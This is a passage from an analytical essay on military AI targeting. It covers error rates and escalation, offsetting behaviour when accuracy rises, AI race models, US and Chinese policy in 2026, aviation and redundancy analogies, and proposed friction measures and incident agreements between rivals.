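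Civilian deaths could fall while the risk of escalation rises, because the number of civilians a strike kills does not determine whether it widens a war. The Minab strike was one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades, but the United States and Iran were already at war, so it is hard to tell whether Iran fought any differently because of it. The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His death was intended, so it would not appear in any count of mistakes, however strongly Iran reacted. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo hurt nobody, but it could have led to a clash with a nuclear power.

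To find out whether AI has reduced mistakes, and whether fewer mistakes have meant less escalation, researchers would need records like these:

| Record | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Which decisions used AI, and for what | Whether errors are more or less common with AI |
| All recommendations, including those that people rejected | The number of decisions and the reviewers' catch rate |
| Decisions made before AI, under the same rules of engagement | Whether the software or the rules changed the results |
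| The age of the data behind each target | How many errors came from old information |
| Independent checks on a random sample of strikes | Errors that nobody reported |
| The opponent's response to each error | Whether the error led to escalation |

Some of the data needed to answer this question could be collected. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report, required by Congress, on civilian harm from American operations. In that report, the U.S. accepts responsibility for more than 140 civilian deaths in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Such reports would be far more useful if they also included how AI was used in each strike.

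Researchers could make the best comparison by giving the software to randomly chosen units first and keeping all units under the same rules. If 20% of strikes harmed civilians without AI and 15% did with it, they would need about 900 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Somali comparison had 217 strikes in total, while the Iran campaign had more than enough. Even with a drop from 20% to 15%, the number of harmful strikes would rise if the units with AI struck more than a third more often.

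Escalation is much harder to measure this way, because errors that widen a war are so rare that even 13,000 strikes might not include one. Researchers would also have to study near misses, such as the cancelled boarding of the Chinese ship, and armed forces have good reason to keep these secret.

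## Do more accurate systems end up being used faster and checked less?

Commanders choose how many decisions a system makes and how many people review the results, although the formula for uncaught errors treats the number of decisions as fixed. A lower error rate can lead them to allow more decisions and assign fewer reviewers, so a force can lose the benefit of greater accuracy without anyone being careless.

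### Why a better system gets more work

Suppose the coastal command judges a contact only when the information is worth more than the staff time and the expected harm from error combined, all measured in the same units. Before automation, each judgement took 3 units of staff time. One in 100 was wrong, and a mistake did 200 units of harm on average, which added another 2 units per judgement. The staff therefore ignored every contact worth less than 5 units, including most small boats. The new system takes almost no staff time and errs once in 1,000 judgements, so the total falls to about 0.2 units. Almost every contact in the strait is now worth judging, and often worth judging again a minute later.

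The command is acting sensibly if 200 units covers all the harm from a mistake. But a mistake that widens a war also harms the opponent and neighbouring countries, and the command may not count that harm. If the full harm averages 2,000 units per mistake, each judgement causes about 2 units of harm on average, and judging contacts worth between 0.2 and 2 units does more harm than good.

People also trust a system more as it builds a clean record. Suppose the command drops its second reviewer once the system has made 1,000 judgements in a row without a known error. A system that errs once in 1,000 judgements on average has a 37% chance of passing this test on its first attempt. At 40 judgements a day the test takes 25 days, but at 4,000 a day it takes six hours, which may include only one kind of weather and no crisis.

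A military may also deliberately take people out of the decision to fire, to make a threat believable. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically at any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. If Soviet leaders know this, they have to decide whether to start the fighting. But they might think the Americans are bluffing, and the ships might fire by accident. A more accurate system would make such an accident less likely, which would make the tactic more tempting.

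### How much of a safety gain do people use up?

Economists call this kind of response offsetting behaviour. The best-known study of it, published by Sam Peltzman in 1975, examined the safety devices that American law required in cars. Engineering estimates implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that riskier driving and other responses had offset nearly all of the benefit. National figures suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

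Later research has usually found that people offset only part of a safety gain, and sometimes none that researchers can detect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found from data across the United States that seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made drivers careless.

The comparison between drivers and armed forces is imperfect. A driver with better brakes may go a little faster but can't make a hundred times as many journeys, and no rival punishes a driver for slowing down. A force can also offset a gain in accuracy by both deciding more often and checking less. The table shows how the number of uncaught errors changes when the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level. The last column assumes that the share of errors getting past the checks rises fivefold, as it did for the coastal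 command.

| Increase in decisions | Uncaught errors with equally good checks | Uncaught errors with weaker checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 times as many as before | 0.5 times |
| 3-fold | 0.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10-fold | The same | 5 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 50 times |

If the number of decisions triples or the checks weaken, the force still makes fewer uncaught errors than before, but if both happen, it makes more. Evidence that such changes usually offset only part of the gain from greater accuracy is therefore only mildly reassuring, because together they can outweigh the whole gain.

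Forces sometimes restore checks, as the US Army did with its Patriots after the shootdowns of 2003. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir changed its targeting software to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. Both corrections came only after people had died, and users of a system that rarely errs have few such failures to learn from.

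### A race in which safer technology raises the risk

Competition gives a force another reason to use gains in accuracy to act faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get ahead. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, less obviously, how much they know about one another's capabilities.

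The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens when the technology itself becomes safer. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each is at one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance after each round. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, such as an unintended nuclear war. A state at the highest level has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

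The harm to each state is 1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and *e* if it loses, where *e* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two. Both states would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Making the powerful version safer makes each use less dangerous, but it may also lead a state that had settled for the weaker version to switch to the powerful one. Its rival then has to follow or risk losing. The table shows the results for two states that are both at the middle stage of knowledge. It uses the values that Stafford and colleagues chose for their examples, including a 5% chance of disaster each time a state uses the weaker version.

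| Chance of disaster per use of the powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster, *e* = 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster, *e* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 23% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Between the less hostile states, cutting the danger of the powerful version from 22% to 20% more than doubles the total risk, because both states start using it. The total risk falls below its original level only once that danger drops below about 8%.

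A safety improvement therefore raises the total risk only if states were holding back and the improvement is large enough to tempt them to use the powerful version but too small to make up for that change in behaviour. The more hostile states already use the powerful version at 22%, so every improvement helps them. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. However, enmity itself never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous.

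For decision tempo, the powerful version could be software that fires without waiting for approval, and the weaker version the same software with a reviewer. The comparison is loose because the model has a single prize that ends the contest, whereas two navies watching a strait may compete for decades without either winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. A force should therefore be less tempted to skip review on a routine patrol than in a crisis. The paper also qualifies the earlier result about information. In its model, states that can see each other's capabilities generally run less risk than states that know only their own, except when a small lead is highly decisive.

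Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so real rivals who fail to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one. Nobody has tested the model against the behaviour of real forces. The model shows that a safety improvement can backfire between rational governments, but not how often this happens.

### What the United States and China have declared

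On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), issued a memo setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. The unclassified text gives no estimate of either risk and does not discuss unintended escalation.

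Most of the memo is about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast its forces decide. But one of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). The leading projects must report monthly on how quickly they deploy systems and complete operational cycles, but the memo has no matching requirement to report errors.

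It also weakens some checks before deployment. Hegseth ordered officials to remove "blockers", including testing and certification policies that slow the fielding of new systems, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The department also wants to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. At one test a minute, 30 days allows 43,200 tests, but three million are needed to show that grave errors are rarer than one in a million.

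Hegseth was blunter in a speech in Texas a few days later, praising Elon Musk's method as "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell", the Lowy Institute reports. The Department of the Air Force has since based its data and AI strategies on the "Speed Wins" priority, according to the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

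The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, would give this policy a permanent organisation. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* that the command will both buy and use equipment, and that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress to establish it. Xinhua, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) that the Pentagon has also sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

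Faster development could also make these systems safer. The command is supposed to let operators and engineers revise equipment together in short cycles, which is close to the remedy Jeffrey Ding drew from the Vincennes and Patriot disasters. Any reduction in mistakes will depend partly on whether operators can use those cycles to slow a system down when they find a fault.

China's official language is more cautious. In a December 2021 position paper submitted to the United Nations, the Chinese government urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned of miscalculation and escalation. It also called for weapons to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. Keating notes that in 2024 China and the United States agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

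A diplomatic paper is weak evidence of what a military will do, and a government that thinks it is behind has a reason to ask its rival for restraint. The Chinese military academics who speculated about a "battlefield singularity" seem to expect the same pressure towards speed that Hegseth does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to win the broader race to build AI far more capable than people.

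### When accuracy buys time

Leaders often act in haste because they are unsure what is happening and fear that waiting will make things worse. Better warning could reduce that uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, acknowledge that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and limits of attention that lead to miscalculation, and that it could help monitor arms control agreements. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists decision times measured in hours among the reasons the Cold War's proxy conflicts did not grow into wars between the great powers. Software that recognised an attack or a false alarm sooner could give leaders back some of that time.

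Whether a force would use the time to wait depends largely on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day of a crisis is 1%, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks. Firing at an opponent who was not attacking counts as 100 units of harm. If the attack is real, a force that can absorb it suffers 5 more units by waiting for it to land than by firing first. A vulnerable force, which would lose most of its launchers, suffers 900 more. After an alarm, each force chooses the option with less expected harm to itself.

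| False alarms per day without an attack | Chance that an alarm is real | Force that can absorb an attack | Vulnerable force | Daily chance that the vulnerable force fires by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | Waits | Waits | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | Waits | Fires | About 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | Waits | Fires | About 0.1% |

The vulnerable force fires whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 10%. With the worst system, it ignores the alarms because they are nearly always false. With a system that produces a tenth as many false alarms, the force begins to act on its alarms and sometimes attacks by mistake. Another tenfold improvement makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The better systems are still worth having to the force because they protect it against real attacks.

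The force that can absorb an attack would fire only if more than 95% certain, so it waits in every case. It can use a more accurate system to find out what happened and prepare a response. Strengthening missile silos, as the Soviet Union did, can therefore do more to prevent a mistaken attack than improving the sensors.

The problem is worse when both sides gain from striking first. Each knows that the other may fire on a false alarm, and that fear makes a real attack more likely. If it raised the daily chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, about 17% of alarms from even the worst of the three systems would be real, which is enough for the vulnerable force to fire.

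Automation can make a nuclear launch either more or less hasty. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Yet a leader who trusts the system to retaliate even if an attack destroys the government has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. The danger is that the system itself may launch by mistake, with nobody left who can stop it.

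Some analysts fear that AI could also find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that countries rely on to survive a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could keep these forces hidden, even from far more advanced AI. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A country could therefore lose the time that better warning gave it just because its rival announced a breakthrough in tracking submarines.

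## Where have falling error rates outrun rising volume, and could conflict copy it?

Heavier use does not always cancel a gain in safety. Western-built commercial jets made 1.8 million flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Yet fatal accidents fell from an average of about 11 a year in 1959 to 2015 to three a year in 2016 to 2025, based on figures in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

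### How flying became safer in total

Boeing compares the ten years to 2025 with the ten years before. Departures rose 22%, and accidents changed as follows:

| | Change in rate per flight | Change in number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All accidents | −35% | About −20% |
| Accidents that destroyed the aircraft | −58% | Nearly −50% |
| Fatal accidents | −60% | About −50% |

The number of fatal accidents fell less than the fatal accident rate because there were more flights. The rate fell by 60% while flights rose by 22%, so there were about 51% fewer fatal accidents. Flights would have had to increase to 2.5 times their earlier number to cancel out the lower rate.

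Accident figures for a single year are a poor guide to the long-term trend. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted 38 million flights in 2025. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because the crash of Air India flight 171 killed 260 people. Airbus and Boeing both leave that crash out of their figures because investigators have not yet settled its cause. Total accidents had risen from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), defines accidents differently and counts eight fatal ones in 2025, one more than in 2024. But its fatal accident rate fell over a longer period, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

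The improvement took decades. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures a passenger's risk of death per boarding. That risk fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 (MIT News) to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (Fortune, 2025), and Barnett found that it roughly halved every ten years. The number of decisions at the coastal command rose a hundredfold as soon as it switched on its new system, and offsetting that rise at aviation's pace would take about 66 years.

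Airbus credits better technology, training and regulation for the fall in accident rates. Navigation displays and terrain warnings helped cut the rate of crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground by 87% between the second and third generations of jets. Flight computers that keep a pilot within safe limits helped cut loss-of-control accidents by 91% between the third and fourth generations. Airbus sells fourth-generation jets, so it has an interest in this explanation. The older jets also flew when training and ground equipment were worse.

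Devices such as terrain warnings make flights safer, but they don't let an airline fly a hundred times as often. The number of flights depends on how many people want to travel and how many aircraft the airlines buy. Targeting software, by contrast, improves accuracy and raises tempo at the same time, so a force that buys it for accuracy also gets a faster tempo.

### Three copies and a vote

Computers come closer to the military case, since they carry out billions of operations a second and hardware faults still rarely corrupt a result that anyone uses. One method is to run three copies of a component and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy fails independently with probability p, all three fail with probability p³, and exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives:

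probability that the vote fails = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, so the system could do 34 times as much work as a single copy with the same number of failures. With five copies, the failure rate falls to about 0.001%, enough to offset a thousandfold increase in work.

Spacecraft and aircraft controls use this kind of voting. Ordinary computers mostly rely on cheaper forms of redundancy. Memory chips can store a few extra bits with each piece of data, which lets the hardware find and repair a flipped bit. A computer that receives a damaged message can request it again. With voting, a small language model also completed a million-move puzzle without a mistake.

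Voting reduces errors this much only if the copies fail independently. If a tenth of each copy's failures had a cause that hit all three copies, the vote would fail about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with fully independent failures. Each copy must also be right more often than not. Suppose a system is 99% accurate overall but misreads 60% of airliners with broken transponders. Even if the three copies' errors on those contacts were otherwise independent, the majority would be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy. Voting would therefore improve average accuracy while slightly increasing errors on the contacts that matter most for escalation.

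### Do the same conditions hold in conflict?

Airlines and computer engineers both use checks that fail for different reasons. A pilot and an air traffic controller look at different instruments, and a particle that flips a bit in one chip doesn't affect the others. A military force can do something similar without anyone's permission by comparing a radar track with a second radar or a flight schedule, though this takes equipment and time.

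Feedback is harder to get in conflict than in aviation or data storage. A pilot knows within minutes whether a landing went well, and a computer can immediately check a stored file against its checksum. But an officer may never learn whether the vehicle in a drone's video belonged to the enemy. The people best placed to find out may also prefer not to, because the answer could end a career.

Countries share lessons from aviation accidents under the Chicago Convention, a treaty that obliges them to investigate accidents and report the findings. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. Africa had the lowest share, 19%, and the highest accident rate. Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest share, 81%, but their accident rate was still well above the world average, so completing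 reports is not enough by itself to keep accident rates low. In conflict, an enemy who read a report explaining how a missile battery had mistaken an airliner for a bomber would also learn how to cause the same mistake. Forces can share such reports with their own units and close allies, but a rival will probably see very little.

Flight crews can reverse most of the steps that lead to a crash. A pilot who dislikes a landing approach can climb away and try again, using some extra fuel. Similarly, a program can discard a bad result before anything depends on it. A military force can reverse a decision only until its commit point, after which the action cannot be undone.

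The largest difference between aviation and conflict is that conflict has an opponent. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military action from its accident figures, so the Iranian missile strike on flight PS752 would not count. Aviation's record therefore shows how well people can prevent accidents when nobody is trying to cause them.

Airlines now face some deliberate interference. IATA's reports of satellite navigation jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, rose 193%. IATA considers this dangerous but says that backup systems still support safe flight. This is a mild test of those backups, because most of the interference is probably meant to stop drones and missiles, not to bring down airliners. An enemy in war would look for cases where the backups also fail. Hall, an analyst for the US Joint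 Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that autonomous systems can be deceived in ways people can't, because they lack the common sense to judge faulty data. Hall added that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an enemy that adapts.

The conditions hold best for mistakes within one force. When the USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets, the Navy had the records of both the ship and the aircraft, and everyone involved wanted to prevent a repeat. A force could plausibly reduce friendly fire the way airlines reduced crashes. Mistakes involving a rival are more likely to escalate a conflict, and the force has only its own records of them.

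### Measures that would bring some of the conditions back

United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* calls for "deliberate friction", meaning extra validation steps and human involvement where a fast mistake would be most dangerous. It also acknowledges that a three-second delay could matter against a hypersonic missile or a cyberattack. The table applies the idea of deliberate friction to five measures.

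| Measure | What it changes in the model | Military cost | How an opponent could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on engagements per hour | Number of decisions, especially between an error and its detection | Some real attackers get through | Send more missiles or decoys than the limit allows |
| Automatic pause after a warning sign | Branching ratio | Lost time and initiative | Trigger the pause, then attack |
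| Limits on area and duration | Number of decisions, and the severity of the worst errors | Targets outside the limits escape | Fire from just beyond the boundary, or falsify the weapon's position |
| Separate approval to alert, aim and fire | Number of checkpoints, and the correction window | Slower response and more staff | Attack between stages, or provoke false starts until crews stop taking them seriously |
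| Delay before an irreversible act | Correction window | Moving targets escape | Move launchers more often than the delay allows |

A limit on engagements works best against a fault that repeats. Suppose a battery has 40 missiles and can fire one every five seconds. If a software fault made it treat every aircraft as hostile, it could fire them all in just over three minutes. If its crew needed ten minutes to recognise the fault, a limit of four launches in ten minutes would prevent 36 of the 40 wrong shots. But the same limit would let through at least eight of 12 incoming missiles in a real attack. It also would not prevent the first wrong shot, which might hit an airliner.

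Automatic pauses interrupt the chain of reactions, much as trading halts do. If each action triggers 1.5 reactions on average, a chain contains about eight actions after three rounds and 113 after nine. A pause after the third round would keep the total near eight. One side can achieve much of this alone, since its opponent's software soon runs out of new actions to answer. A pause does not help against a deliberate attack, and in the first minutes the side that pauses may be unable to tell such an attack from an automated chain of reactions.

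Limits on area and duration suit weapons that nobody can correct after launch. A drone swarm could have permission to attack tanks within a ten-kilometre square for 20 minutes, after which it must return or disarm. This would settle whether it may keep hunting tanks that have scattered, and would keep it away from a border or an airline route. However, a weapon that relies on satellite navigation could cross the boundary without detecting that it had done so. Spoofing is making this a more practical concern, so the weapon would need a second way to find its position.

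Requiring separate approvals gives people a reason to look again as an action becomes more serious. Officials apparently caught the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo this way, shortly before the planned boarding. Each approval helps only if the person giving it has new evidence or time to question the old evidence. The early stages can also cause trouble, because an opponent who sees a ship aim its radar may not know that another approval is still needed.

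If errors come to light after ten minutes on average, the exponential model implies that a 46-minute delay stops 99% of them. That would offset a hundredfold rise in decisions, provided somebody uses the time to check.

Delaying each strike on a fixed target need not reduce the number of strikes per day. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If every strike on a building had waited an hour for someone to check a recent image, the force could still have struck 340 a day, provided it had enough people and images for the checks. Buildings such as the school in Minab stay in place during the wait. A delay matters more for mobile missile launchers, because a crew that learns of it can fire and leave before it ends.

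Commanders would presumably exempt self-defence from most of these measures, because a frigate's crew cannot wait an hour while a missile approaches. That exemption would cover some of the worst mistakes on record, because the crews that shot down the Tornado, the Iranian airliner in 1988 and flight PS752 all believed they faced an attack. An opponent could also make a harmless aircraft look threatening to provoke a shot under the exemption.

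A government can give air defenders fewer chances to mistake an airliner for a threat by closing or restricting its airspace. IATA asks states to do this when military activity endangers airliners, but Iran had not closed its airspace on the morning its forces shot down flight PS752. If it had, the operator could not have mistaken a departing airliner for a missile. Closing airspace costs airlines money and may lead an opponent to expect an attack. An enemy could also send a military aircraft along an empty airline route, but the defenders would be right to suspect it.

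### Agreements between rivals

A force can adopt all of these measures alone, but some work better if its rival adopts them too. The usual precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of one another and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, but it did not require either side to give up any weapons. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and meet regularly to review them.

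*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. The agreement would give countries a forum to share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

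Washington and Beijing have gone further in some areas than others, and their commitments differ in form:

| Date | Subject | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi, not a treaty |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on AI | Matching written statements from both governments |
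| September 2026 | Military crisis communication | Written promise to conclude a memorandum |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | A US official's spoken account |

The September statements are the clearest recent commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council. Their wording on the incident channel is nearly identical, except that the American text calls AI "super intelligence". Both governments agreed to establish the channel, but neither passage defines an incident or specifies who will answer a call. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude their memorandum "as soon as possible". The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and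 the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

If the channel works, an opponent could learn sooner that an apparent attack was an accident. That would help in a crisis lasting hours, such as one that began with a mistaken alert, but an exchange of fire between two swarms would end before anyone made a call. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would need a way to check the claim.

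The November understanding is much less certain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would cover every shot from an automated missile battery, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

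Even a precise agreement would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare limits on AI with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No similar measurement would show whether a launcher waits for a person's approval, because that may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

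Rules about visible behaviour can be checked without inspecting software. In 1972 a captain could see whether a Soviet ship was aiming its guns, and today a radar can measure how close a drone comes to a ship. The United States and China could agree to keep their uncrewed vessels and aircraft at least a kilometre from each other's crewed ships, and each could write the limit into its own software. There would then be fewer close encounters to misread, and each side could check the other's compliance from its own logs. A rival could still abuse the rule by sending drones into a narrow channel to force ships to turn aside, so the agreement would also have to specify who gives way.
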